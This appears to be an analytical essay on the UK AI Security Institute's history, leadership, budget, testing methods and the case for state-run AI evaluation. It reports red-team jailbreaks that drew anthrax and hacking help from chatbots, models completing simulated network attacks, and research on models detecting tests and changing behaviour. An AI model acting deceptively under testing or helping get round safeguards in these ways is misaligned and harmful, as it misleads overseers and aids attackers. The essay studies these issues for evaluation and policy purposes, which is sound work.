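# The UK AI Security Institute and the case for doing what only the state can do

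## What is the AI Security Institute, and what did its leaders set out to build?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, to learn whether a model could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether it might escape human control. These structured tests are called evaluations, and running them before the developer releases a model is called pre-deployment testing. The institute also funds outside research, gives away testing software, and advises ministers and the security agencies.

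The AI Security Institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. (Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses.) Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In October Sunak announced that an AI Safety Institute would continue the work longer term, and the institute began in November, at the time of the international AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. It took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a letter to a Commons committee from Peter Kyle (2025), then science and technology secretary.

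Through all these changes the institute remained part of a ministry. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) described it as a start-up inside government, but the usual Treasury controls still applied. Its spending went through the accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose ministers answered for it to Parliament, and Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the secretary of state. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

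### The people

Hogarth had investments in the industry he was about to examine. Under the terms in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he gave up his shares in Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and in two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He did so at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he gained nothing from any later rise. He gave up a large gain, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed Hogarth as its chair.

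Oliver Ilott, the first director, was a civil servant who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. He left the institute in 2025 to become interim director general for AI at DSIT, a post whose responsibilities included the institute, according to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2026 he moved to lead a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). That body handles the government's overall AI strategy and is not a revival of the 2023 taskforce.

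Jade Leung joined the institute in October 2023 from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. She became the institute's chief technology officer the following spring and, in August 2025, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

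After Ilott, Adam Beaumont was interim director for most of a year. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the newsletter Transformer revealed his appointment in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) named Henry de Zoete as the new director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, led the work to set up the institute. Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce. On 30 November 2026 the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), describing them jointly as its directors.

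### Counting state capacity

The prime minister asked Hogarth to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. Hogarth issued four progress reports in his first year, modelled on the updates start-ups send to investors. When he arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years' experience in the field. By 7 September, eleven weeks into the work, the team had more than 50 years of experience between them. Hogarth tentatively proposed this combined experience as the measure of state capacity in frontier AI, meaning the government's ability to do the work with its own people.

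Hogarth never explained the measure at length, but his first two reports suggest two reasons for it. In the first, he quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". If the state lacked people who understood the technology, then hiring them was progress, and he could count their experience before the team had finished any tests. In the second report, published on 30 October, he called persuading leading researchers to join the government the hardest challenge so far (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Pay in the industry had risen sharply, and the big laboratories also offered prestige and a better chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. A running total of experience therefore tracked the part of the plan most likely to fail, and publishing it allowed outsiders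 to hold him to account.

The total had reached 150 years by then. The second report also announced the hiring of Leung and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, as well as a network of 11 partner organisations. Hogarth's team had helped to launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, to give public researchers computing power closer to what companies had. The team was also preparing demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress for the Bletchley summit.

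By the third report, in February 2024, growth had slowed. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) gave a total of 168 years and called it the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator). David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who had helped set up the institute, was returning to academic work, and Chowdhury was stepping away too. More importantly, the institute had begun pre-deployment testing on models from leading companies. Hogarth also gave a headcount for the first time, reporting 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

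In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, Hogarth wrote of "over 30 technical researchers" but no longer gave a figure for their experience. He organised the report around the institute's products. The institute had published its first technical results, from tests it ran in April on publicly available models, and had found that even basic tricks could get round the models' safeguards. It had also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. It planned to open an office in San Francisco.

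Dropping the measure was probably right. Hogarth never defined a year of frontier AI experience or explained how he counted people such as Yarin Gal, a research director who kept his post at Oxford. The total also didn't show how the experience was spread. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 technical researchers, they averaged a little over seven years each, but 56 junior researchers with three years each would have produced the same total. The count left out expertise outside AI, although the advisory board already included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, and testing whether a model can help with weapons requires people who know about weapons. Above all, it measured what had gone into the institute, not whether the staff had a model to test, whether their tests were any good, or whether a company or minister had done anything differently as a result.

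Six months later, on the institute's first anniversary, Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had worked with it. The number of models evaluated is a better guide to what the institute was for, though Ilott and Leung did not separate models tested before release from those tested afterwards, which anyone with enough expertise could have examined. They also gave no headcount to compare with Hogarth's target. They described three lines of work: testing models, encouraging safety research elsewhere, and working with governments and companies on common standards. By July 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026).

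### How the institute tests a model

No single test settles whether a model is dangerous, and Ilott and Leung described a combination of methods. The quickest is an automated question set, in which software asks a model hundreds of questions to get a first indication of what it knows. But a model may answer questions about a subject well and still be little practical help to someone attempting a task in that area.

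In red-teaming, experts act as an adversary. In the form Ilott and Leung described, specialists in a particular threat work through detailed scenarios with the model to see how much it can help. The institute's red team also attacks the safeguards meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The New York Times watched four of its members try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot, which at first refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The team reports these weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them.

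A human uplift study is closer to a medical trial. Researchers recruit people who stand in for the likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and measure how much access to an AI model helps them complete a potentially harmful task. A model that recites facts its users could easily find elsewhere may produce very little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

The fourth kind, agent evaluations, became more important as the models changed. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, rather than only answering questions like a simple chatbot. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote that the institute's teams were building tasks to track whether AI systems could help carry out a threat, such as a form of cybercrime, from beginning to end. They were also making their own agents as strong as they could, and had reached the top three on GAIA, a public test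 for general AI assistants. Strong agents matter because a tester who connects a good model to poor tools will underestimate it. By May 2026 the tasks included a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

All four methods depend on the model behaving in a test as it would in use. The institute's researchers also study whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour in response.

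### Powers, staff and money

Ilott and Leung wrote that the company that made a model remains responsible for its safety. They said that the evaluations are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. The institute keeps some results back because they contain sensitive material.

The institute is also not a regulator. It cannot forbid a release or fine a company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make developers share their models. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give it binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, did not take up the idea. She said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security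 Institute*, 2025).

The AI Security Institute is well funded for a body without powers. It reports a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Including policy, operations and national security staff, it employed about 200 people in June 2026, according to *Director AISI*, its advertisement for the post that de Zoete later filled. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

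The difficulty Hogarth described in 2023 has eased but not gone away. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down far more at AI companies. Speed was also a problem, because AI companies often take someone from application to first day in about a week, while the civil service normally has to hold an open competition for each post. From 2024 the institute worked on a way round this with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), it approved whole classes of specialist appointment in advance, without open competition, provided that the institute interviewed candidates several times and reported on whom it hired. The commission has since extended the arrangement to other organisations.

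## Why should a state institute do what others cannot?

No single text contains the whole case for the institute. The nearest is its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Michelle Donelan, then science and technology secretary, presented to Parliament. Hogarth had given the fullest account by any of the institute's leaders two months earlier, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Leung and Ilott each added something in 2024. Put together, their argument has six premises:

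1. Governments can make good policy on advanced AI only if they understand it better than they did in 2023, as DSIT argued.
2. Companies should not be the only judges of their own models. Hogarth made this point repeatedly.
3. Some tests need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. This was DSIT's claim about national-security evaluations.
4. The gravest risks are the responsibility of governments, as Ilott and Leung wrote.
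5. Some useful research will not happen unless the state steps in. DSIT wanted the institute to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing.
6. The institute has too few people to do everything, so time it spends on work that others could do comes out of work that they could not.

The conclusion is that the state should have its own institute, and that the institute should concentrate on what nobody else can or will do. The sixth premise is the one that nobody stated outright. Without it, the others would justify creating the institute but would give it no reason to leave anything to universities and companies. The AI Safety Institute (2024) came close to stating it when it wrote, in describing its approach to evaluations, that it could not test every released model and would focus its pre-deployment testing where it added most value.

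### Four reasons for using the state

The premises conflate four reasons for giving work to the state: access to secret information, independence from commercial interests, public authority, and gaps that others have left.

Secret knowledge matters because national-security evaluators begin by working out how someone might do harm and which steps would now stop an attacker. They then test whether a model could help with those steps. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says this detailed work often requires highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might take them. A company can test how well its model answers questions about viruses, but it is much less likely to know which step stopped a particular terrorist group. A government that knows this has good reason not to publish it.

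Hogarth told the Lords that companies had been trying to work out the security implications of their software without the state's experts on cyber and biological attacks. He wanted to bring those experts together with AI researchers, so his advisory board included both the director of GCHQ and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

But DSIT overstated the point when it wrote that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security". For the Bletchley summit, the taskforce had worked with Trail of Bits, a private security firm, to measure how far language models could help a novice carry out a cyber-attack. The state also controls who sees its secrets, so it can share them with outsiders who do the work. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, told the Communications and Digital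 Committee that the institute already worked with the security services and was MI5's first public partner.

Secrecy doesn't explain why the work needed a new institute, either. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence beside Hogarth, asked why the Ministry of Defence was not doing it. His own partial answer was that a separate central team is good at absorbing deep technical expertise quickly, though it struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. Such a team made sense when the government employed hardly any frontier AI researchers, but Lawrence's warning also applies to the institute, because its findings are of little use if they stay inside it.

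Hogarth's argument for independence from commerce does not depend on secrets. He wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report that evaluations needed "a neutral third party", because otherwise companies would be marking their own homework. He told the Lords that OpenAI had made "a really earnest effort" to assess GPT-4 before release, but that such an arrangement could not last, given how powerful the technology might become. DSIT added that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results. It also thought a neutral body could act as a go-between for rival companies, since competition law and worries about intellectual property make it hard for them to share information.

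A body can be independent of AI companies without being part of a state. The AI Security Institute's own staff accepted this when they credited independent evaluations by "governments or other third parties" with benefits such as checking companies' claims and helping companies improve their safeguards. They named only one additional benefit of a state evaluator, its ability to bring national-security information into the tests.

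The state also has its own interests in AI, and a government that wants to use AI models has reason to hope that they pass the institute's tests. In the founding paper, DSIT hoped that the institute's work would "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI in Britain. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services. DSIT sensibly gave that job to a separate policy team when it created the institute, but the team and the institute remained in the same department. Defence raises a similar problem. After the change of name in 2025, the American research group AI Now Institute published its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It took the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence.

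Only a state can supply public authority. Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute focused on "the gravest of risks which are the sober responsibility of governments". Leung gave a reason when she told Billy Perrigo of *Time* in 2024 that decisions about AI should rest with "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", outside the companies that develop it. Unlike a company or charity, a government answers to voters who can remove it, and Parliament can give a public body the legal power to demand information or stop a product from going on sale.

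This is a better argument for a regulator than for the institute Leung helped to run. The AI Security Institute describes itself as combining "the authority of government" with the expertise and agility of the private sector, but without a regulator's powers it can only inform the people who decide whether to release a model. Ilott and Leung knew this, and welcomed the government's plan at the time to establish the institute in an Act of Parliament because it would bring the power and independence they thought they needed. In June 2026 a member of the Lords was still asking for the institute to have the power to delay dangerous launches, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even with such powers, the state could be responsible for a risk without doing all the work itself, just as a government responsible for the safety of its bridges can pay private engineers to inspect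 them.

The remaining reason, filling gaps, covers two situations. A university may be unable to do some work because it requires secret information, and that obstacle could last for decades. Or the university may not have done the work yet, in which case the state's reason for doing it disappears once someone else begins. In 2023 DSIT wrote that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models. By October 2026 Anthropic was working with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, as well as SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

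Lawrence doubted that the gap had been as wide as Hogarth suggested. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that he felt "a little annoyed" to hear about the lack of expertise in government, having worked with it for seven years. He pointed to two publicly funded research programmes, one on trustworthy autonomous systems and one on responsible AI, worth £30 million each. Neither put a team with early access to companies' models inside the government, as Hogarth was trying to do. But Lawrence was right that a new body can easily overlook what the state is already paying for. He also gave a good reason for public money to fill some gaps, which is that the market would deal with a problem if it were easy and profitable to solve. Charities can pay for unprofitable work too, so here the state's advantage is mostly the size of its budget.

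### Comparative advantage

Only legal authority and control of state secrets, of the things on this list, therefore belong to the state alone. Much of the work DSIT planned for the institute, such as research into better testing methods, needs neither. In deciding how much of that work the institute should do, it helps to distinguish tasks that only it can do from tasks in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning that it would give up less of its other work to do them than others would. It can have a comparative advantage in a task without being the best at it.

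Suppose that in a month a state team can make either four public test suites or four threat assessments, while a university team can make three suites or one assessment. The state team is better at both tasks, but neither is work that only the state can do. The state gives up one assessment for each suite it makes, while the university gives up only a third of one. The university therefore has the comparative advantage in suites, and the two teams can produce more between them if it concentrates on those.

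| How the teams spend the month | Test suites | Threat assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Each team splits its time equally | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The university makes only suites; the state gives them one eighth of its time | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If each splits its time equally between the two tasks, the state makes two suites and two assessments a month, and the university makes one and a half suites and half an assessment. If the university instead produces only suites, it makes three, and the state can make half a suite and three and a half assessments. Together they gain one assessment a month without losing any suites or working longer. So DSIT could be right to want to avoid duplication even if it is wrong about what only governments can do, and the institute should sometimes leave work to people who are worse at it.

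The arithmetic assumes that someone pays the university team. Anyone can use a public test suite without having paid for it, so companies have little reason to fund one. If the university team disappears and the state carries on as before, the total falls from 3.5 suites a month to 0.5. The state must then make more suites itself, giving up an assessment for each one, or pay the university to make them. If money is easier to find than expert staff, the state should pay the university. In practice the institute has done both. It funds outside research, and in November 2024 Ilott and Leung announced that it was releasing dozens of its own evaluations for others to use.

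The other assumption, which may well be false, is that the state team will stay just as good at threat assessments when it has almost stopped making public tests. Hogarth told the Lords that anyone assessing a model's risk to cybersecurity needs expertise in fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular purpose) and in extending what it can do. Researchers also use and improve these skills in open work, and an evaluator who loses them may miss what a capable attacker could get out of a model. In the example, the gain disappears if the state team's rate falls from four assessments a month to about 2.9. Below that rate, the teams would do better to split their time equally.

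It can therefore make sense for the institute to do some research that a university could do just as well, because this keeps its staff good at the secret work. But the same argument could justify almost any project its researchers like, so they should be able to show that what they learn from such research improves their tests.

### Secrecy, charities and security clearance

DSIT complained in 2023 that outsiders could not verify the companies' tests. Three months later the AI Safety Institute said it would keep the details of its own methods confidential and publish only a selection of its results. In 2026 The New York Times reported that the institute shared much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The institute's tests are as hard for the public to check as the ones DSIT criticised.

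The institute replied that people could manipulate its tests if they knew the methods. That is a good reason to hide the questions, because a developer who had seen them could train a model to do well on those questions in particular, and the score would then be a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. It is a weaker reason to withhold results. Some results would be dangerous to publish, but the institute decides which ones, and readers cannot tell whether its selection is fair.

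The institute's secrecy is still less worrying than a company's. It has no model to sell, and it gives its findings to developers, who have good reason to complain about mistakes. Ilott and Leung also reported several joint tests with the American government, which gave another team a chance to notice errors. But all these checks come from governments and companies. Ministers can ask to see the basis for the institute's advice, while the public mostly has to trust it.

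Charities can also provide independence, which poses a different problem for the argument. In October 2026, the charity METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's reasoning about whether its models might pursue goals their developers did not intend. The review relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been one of the taskforce's first partners in 2023, so Hogarth knew that charities could do this sort of work.

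METR had much greater access for a second assessment, in November, which studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where redactions had affected them. METR's staff also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. So METR was willing to publish an awkward judgement, although readers could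 not see much of the evidence for its wider assessment.

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought the rules for auditors would probably disqualify METR.

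These criticisms are reasonable, but most also apply to the state. Leung came to the institute from OpenAI, and many of her colleagues had worked at AI companies. The institute has no legal right to see a model either. It does have public funding and far more staff than a small charity could easily afford. METR's work shows that outside scrutiny of a company does not have to come from a state. The strongest remaining reasons for a state evaluator are that it can use secret information and that Parliament could give it powers no charity will ever have.

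The need for security clearance weakens even the argument from secrets. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that clearance can be slow and restrictive. It can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings, which is a serious problem in a field that recruits worldwide. Where the state is the only body allowed to do the work, it may be unable to use some of the people who would do it best.

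Wallich noted that the institute had still attracted strong specialists, partly because it can hire without open competition. That speeds up hiring but doesn't give recruits clearance to see secret material. A better answer is to divide the work. Researchers without clearance can build the testing software and find ways to draw out a model's full abilities, while cleared colleagues supply knowledge of particular threats. Foreigners can hold senior technical jobs at the institute; its red team is led by an American, Xander Davies, according to The New York Times.

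Dividing the work has a drawback, however. The AI Security Institute's staff wrote that their tests should closely match their account of how harm could occur. A researcher who cannot see that account has to rely on someone else to notice when a test measures the wrong thing.

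## How much of the institute's work has needed a state?

Little of the institute's published work needed a state. That work took money, skilled staff and access to models, which other organisations can also have. But the institute does not publish its most sensitive work, so its publications are a poor guide to how it spends its time.

The middle column below assumes that the outside organisation has enough money and that developers cooperate with it.

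| Work | Could a company, university or charity do it? | Best reason for the institute to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological tests that use secret knowledge | Only if the state shares its secrets | Secret knowledge |
| Official advice based on cyber tests | In part | Public authority |
| Simulated cyber-attacks | Mostly | Links with the security agencies |
| Tests of help with crime | Mostly | Police knowledge |
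| Inspect, the free testing software | Yes | Filling a gap |
| Comparison of open and closed models | Yes | Use in official advice |
| Persuasion experiments | Yes | Scale |
| Research grants | Yes | Scale |
| Bias study | Yes | Weak, as others already did such work |

### Chemical and biological weapons

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas of risk. One is dual-use science, meaning scientific ability that could help someone develop either a vaccine or a weapon. The agenda describes methods and plans for the other five but gives no details for this one. This is what we would expect if the tests drew on state secrets, but it isn't proof, because a university biologist with no access to intelligence could also write questions too dangerous to publish.

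The institute's published results look like work a university could do. Before the Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute tested a set of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. By December 2025, models were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts with laboratory work they couldn't do before, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Developers also run their own tests, as Anthropic did when it evaluated its model Claude Mythos Preview against two chemical and biological threats.

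An evaluation probably needs the state for only part of the work. The state's knowledge of past attempts to make weapons helps a tester choose the right tasks and judge whether a correct answer matters. Chemical and biological testing is still the strongest candidate for work that only the state can do, but the case for it rests on this argument rather than on any published result.

### Two simulated break-ins

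Testing whether models can hack is a mixed case, and the institute has published much more about it. The institute uses two main kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must carry out a long attack and recover when something fails.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. Six days later the institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

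Mythos Preview also became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step network attack, The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. The next month a newer version completed both ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

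The Last Ones was an easy network to attack. The AI Security Institute had built in a vulnerable route for models to find, nobody was defending the network, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and this time the institute planted no route. On 1 December it published results for three OpenAI models, tested without their usual cyber safeguards, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared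 with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to respond to an attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. So the models can attack a fairly well-protected network by themselves, but we cannot tell from this test whether they would escape notice in a real one.

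Most of what went into these tests did not require a government. The private security firm SpecterOps worked with the institute to build Zero Energy. OpenAI offers a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, so testers outside government can also get past some of the usual refusals. Another company, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and also found a sharp rise in ability. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded at 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

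The state mattered more in the design and in what happened afterwards. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend themselves, reviewed the plans for Zero Energy. It deals with attacks that victims never make public, so it can judge whether a simulated network has realistic defences. The NCSC also published advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day the results came out.

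The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It warned that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. A security firm could give the same advice, but readers might suspect it of trying to sell them something.

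Zero Energy took five months to build, and models beat it the first time the institute used it. If tests go out of date this quickly, building them will take more and more staff time. The institute could leave more of this work to firms such as SpecterOps, while its own staff and the NCSC decide which attacks and defences to simulate.

### Work that others could have done

Inspect contains no secrets, and a university or charity could have written it. But shared software has the same funding problem as public test suites, so the institute filled a gap in the market when it paid for Inspect and gave it away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. Being part of a government probably helped, since a foreign government may be happier to adopt another government's software than a tool from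 a company whose models it wants to test. In June 2026 the institute released more of its evaluation software.

The case that the early bias study needed a state is much weaker. The AI Safety Institute created profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, and asked a language model to act as their friend and recommend a career. The institute then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs to see whether the advice changed. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

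This was a good experiment because it tied bias to something that could affect a person's earnings. But anyone with access to a chatbot could have run it. The institute's researchers also repeated an earlier academic study of stereotypes in AI-generated images, using newer models, and found that the bias persisted. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology knew that others worked on such problems, and in the founding paper it named the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Turing Institute and two research programmes whose work the institute would build on.

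The institute's persuasion experiments, published in *Science*, were larger and found that chatbots could change people's political opinions. Psychologists and political scientists often run such experiments, but recruiting enough people is expensive, so the institute's budget was an advantage. Being part of government was a disadvantage, because ministers could use findings about how chatbots change voters' minds, and a university doing the same research would attract less suspicion. The institute's best answer to that suspicion is to publish openly, which gives everyone else the same knowledge.

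Outsiders could also have compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A university could have downloaded the first group and paid to use the second. The research group Epoch AI has done related work from public evidence alone, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*

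The NCSC, though, used the institute's work on the gap between closed and open models to warn that hacking ability similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's would probably reach open models during 2027. Astra launched in November 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would end between March and June 2027. That matters because companies can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open one once people have downloaded it. Researchers outside government could have done this work, but the warning carries more weight coming from a government.

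The AI Security Institute also reports more than £15 million in grant funding. Its Alignment Project pays for research into preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions, even if they attempt to, and into designing systems that would not attempt them, according to *Our priority research areas*. The institute wrote in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that it funds such work because AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them.

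That is a good argument for public money, but the government has other research funders. The institute's advantage is that its testers know where current safeguards fail, which should help it choose useful projects. It could share this knowledge with another funder and spare its own staff from running a grants programme.

### From safety to security

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", including weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the government's announcement (reprinted by the defence industry body ADS Group as *UK AI Security Institute established*). The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The government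 also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Dropping bias as a priority was a real loss. The institute's 2023 founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first priorities for evaluation, but none of the six areas in the 2025 research agenda was about bias. The institute never had a comparable programme on freedom of speech, although DSIT had planned work on disinformation and AI's effects on democracy.

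Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect of research into security risks but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would let systems through before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope.

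Kyle called the changes "the logical next step" and said that a government's main job was to keep its citizens safe (Security Informed, 2025). Hogarth argued in defence that the institute had focused on security from the start. That was true of much of its work, but the institute had also studied bias and now planned to stop, so his defence doesn't answer Birtwistle.

A better defence of leaving out bias is that others can study it, but the institute did not apply this reasoning consistently. Its research agenda kept the work on persuasion and added a programme on "societal resilience", which would use interviews, case studies and data to track problems such as overreliance on AI and disruption to the labour market. Universities can do all of that. The seriousness of the risks explains the institute's choices better than who is able to study them. The institute said it prioritised severe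 and widespread harms, threats to national security and risks that the most advanced models make worse.

It also considered whether solutions were "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". This test is looser than the founding paper's, which favoured research that others could not or would not do. It is closer to comparative advantage, but the institute did not explain how it compared itself with other organisations. The trade association techUK still repeated the 2023 wording when it described the agenda in *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). In a statement published there, Leung said she also wanted to "galvanise other research bodies", so the agenda was partly an attempt to get others to share the work.

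The agenda partly answers Khlaaf. She worried that AI systems used in defence would themselves be open to attack, and the institute planned research on attackers who corrupt a model's training data or hide instructions in its inputs. But the institute also described itself as an "independent technical partner to labs", which is hard to reconcile with the separation from industry she wanted.

The institute's criminal misuse work is a weaker case for state-only research than the involvement of other parts of government suggests. Together they wrote a large set of requests for help with crime, including one asking how to embezzle money from a company without alerting its auditors. A criminologist outside government could have written that question. The institute put the requests to several models and used another model to grade each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial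 one. The Home Office and the police can add knowledge of how criminals are using AI, which should help the team choose what to test.

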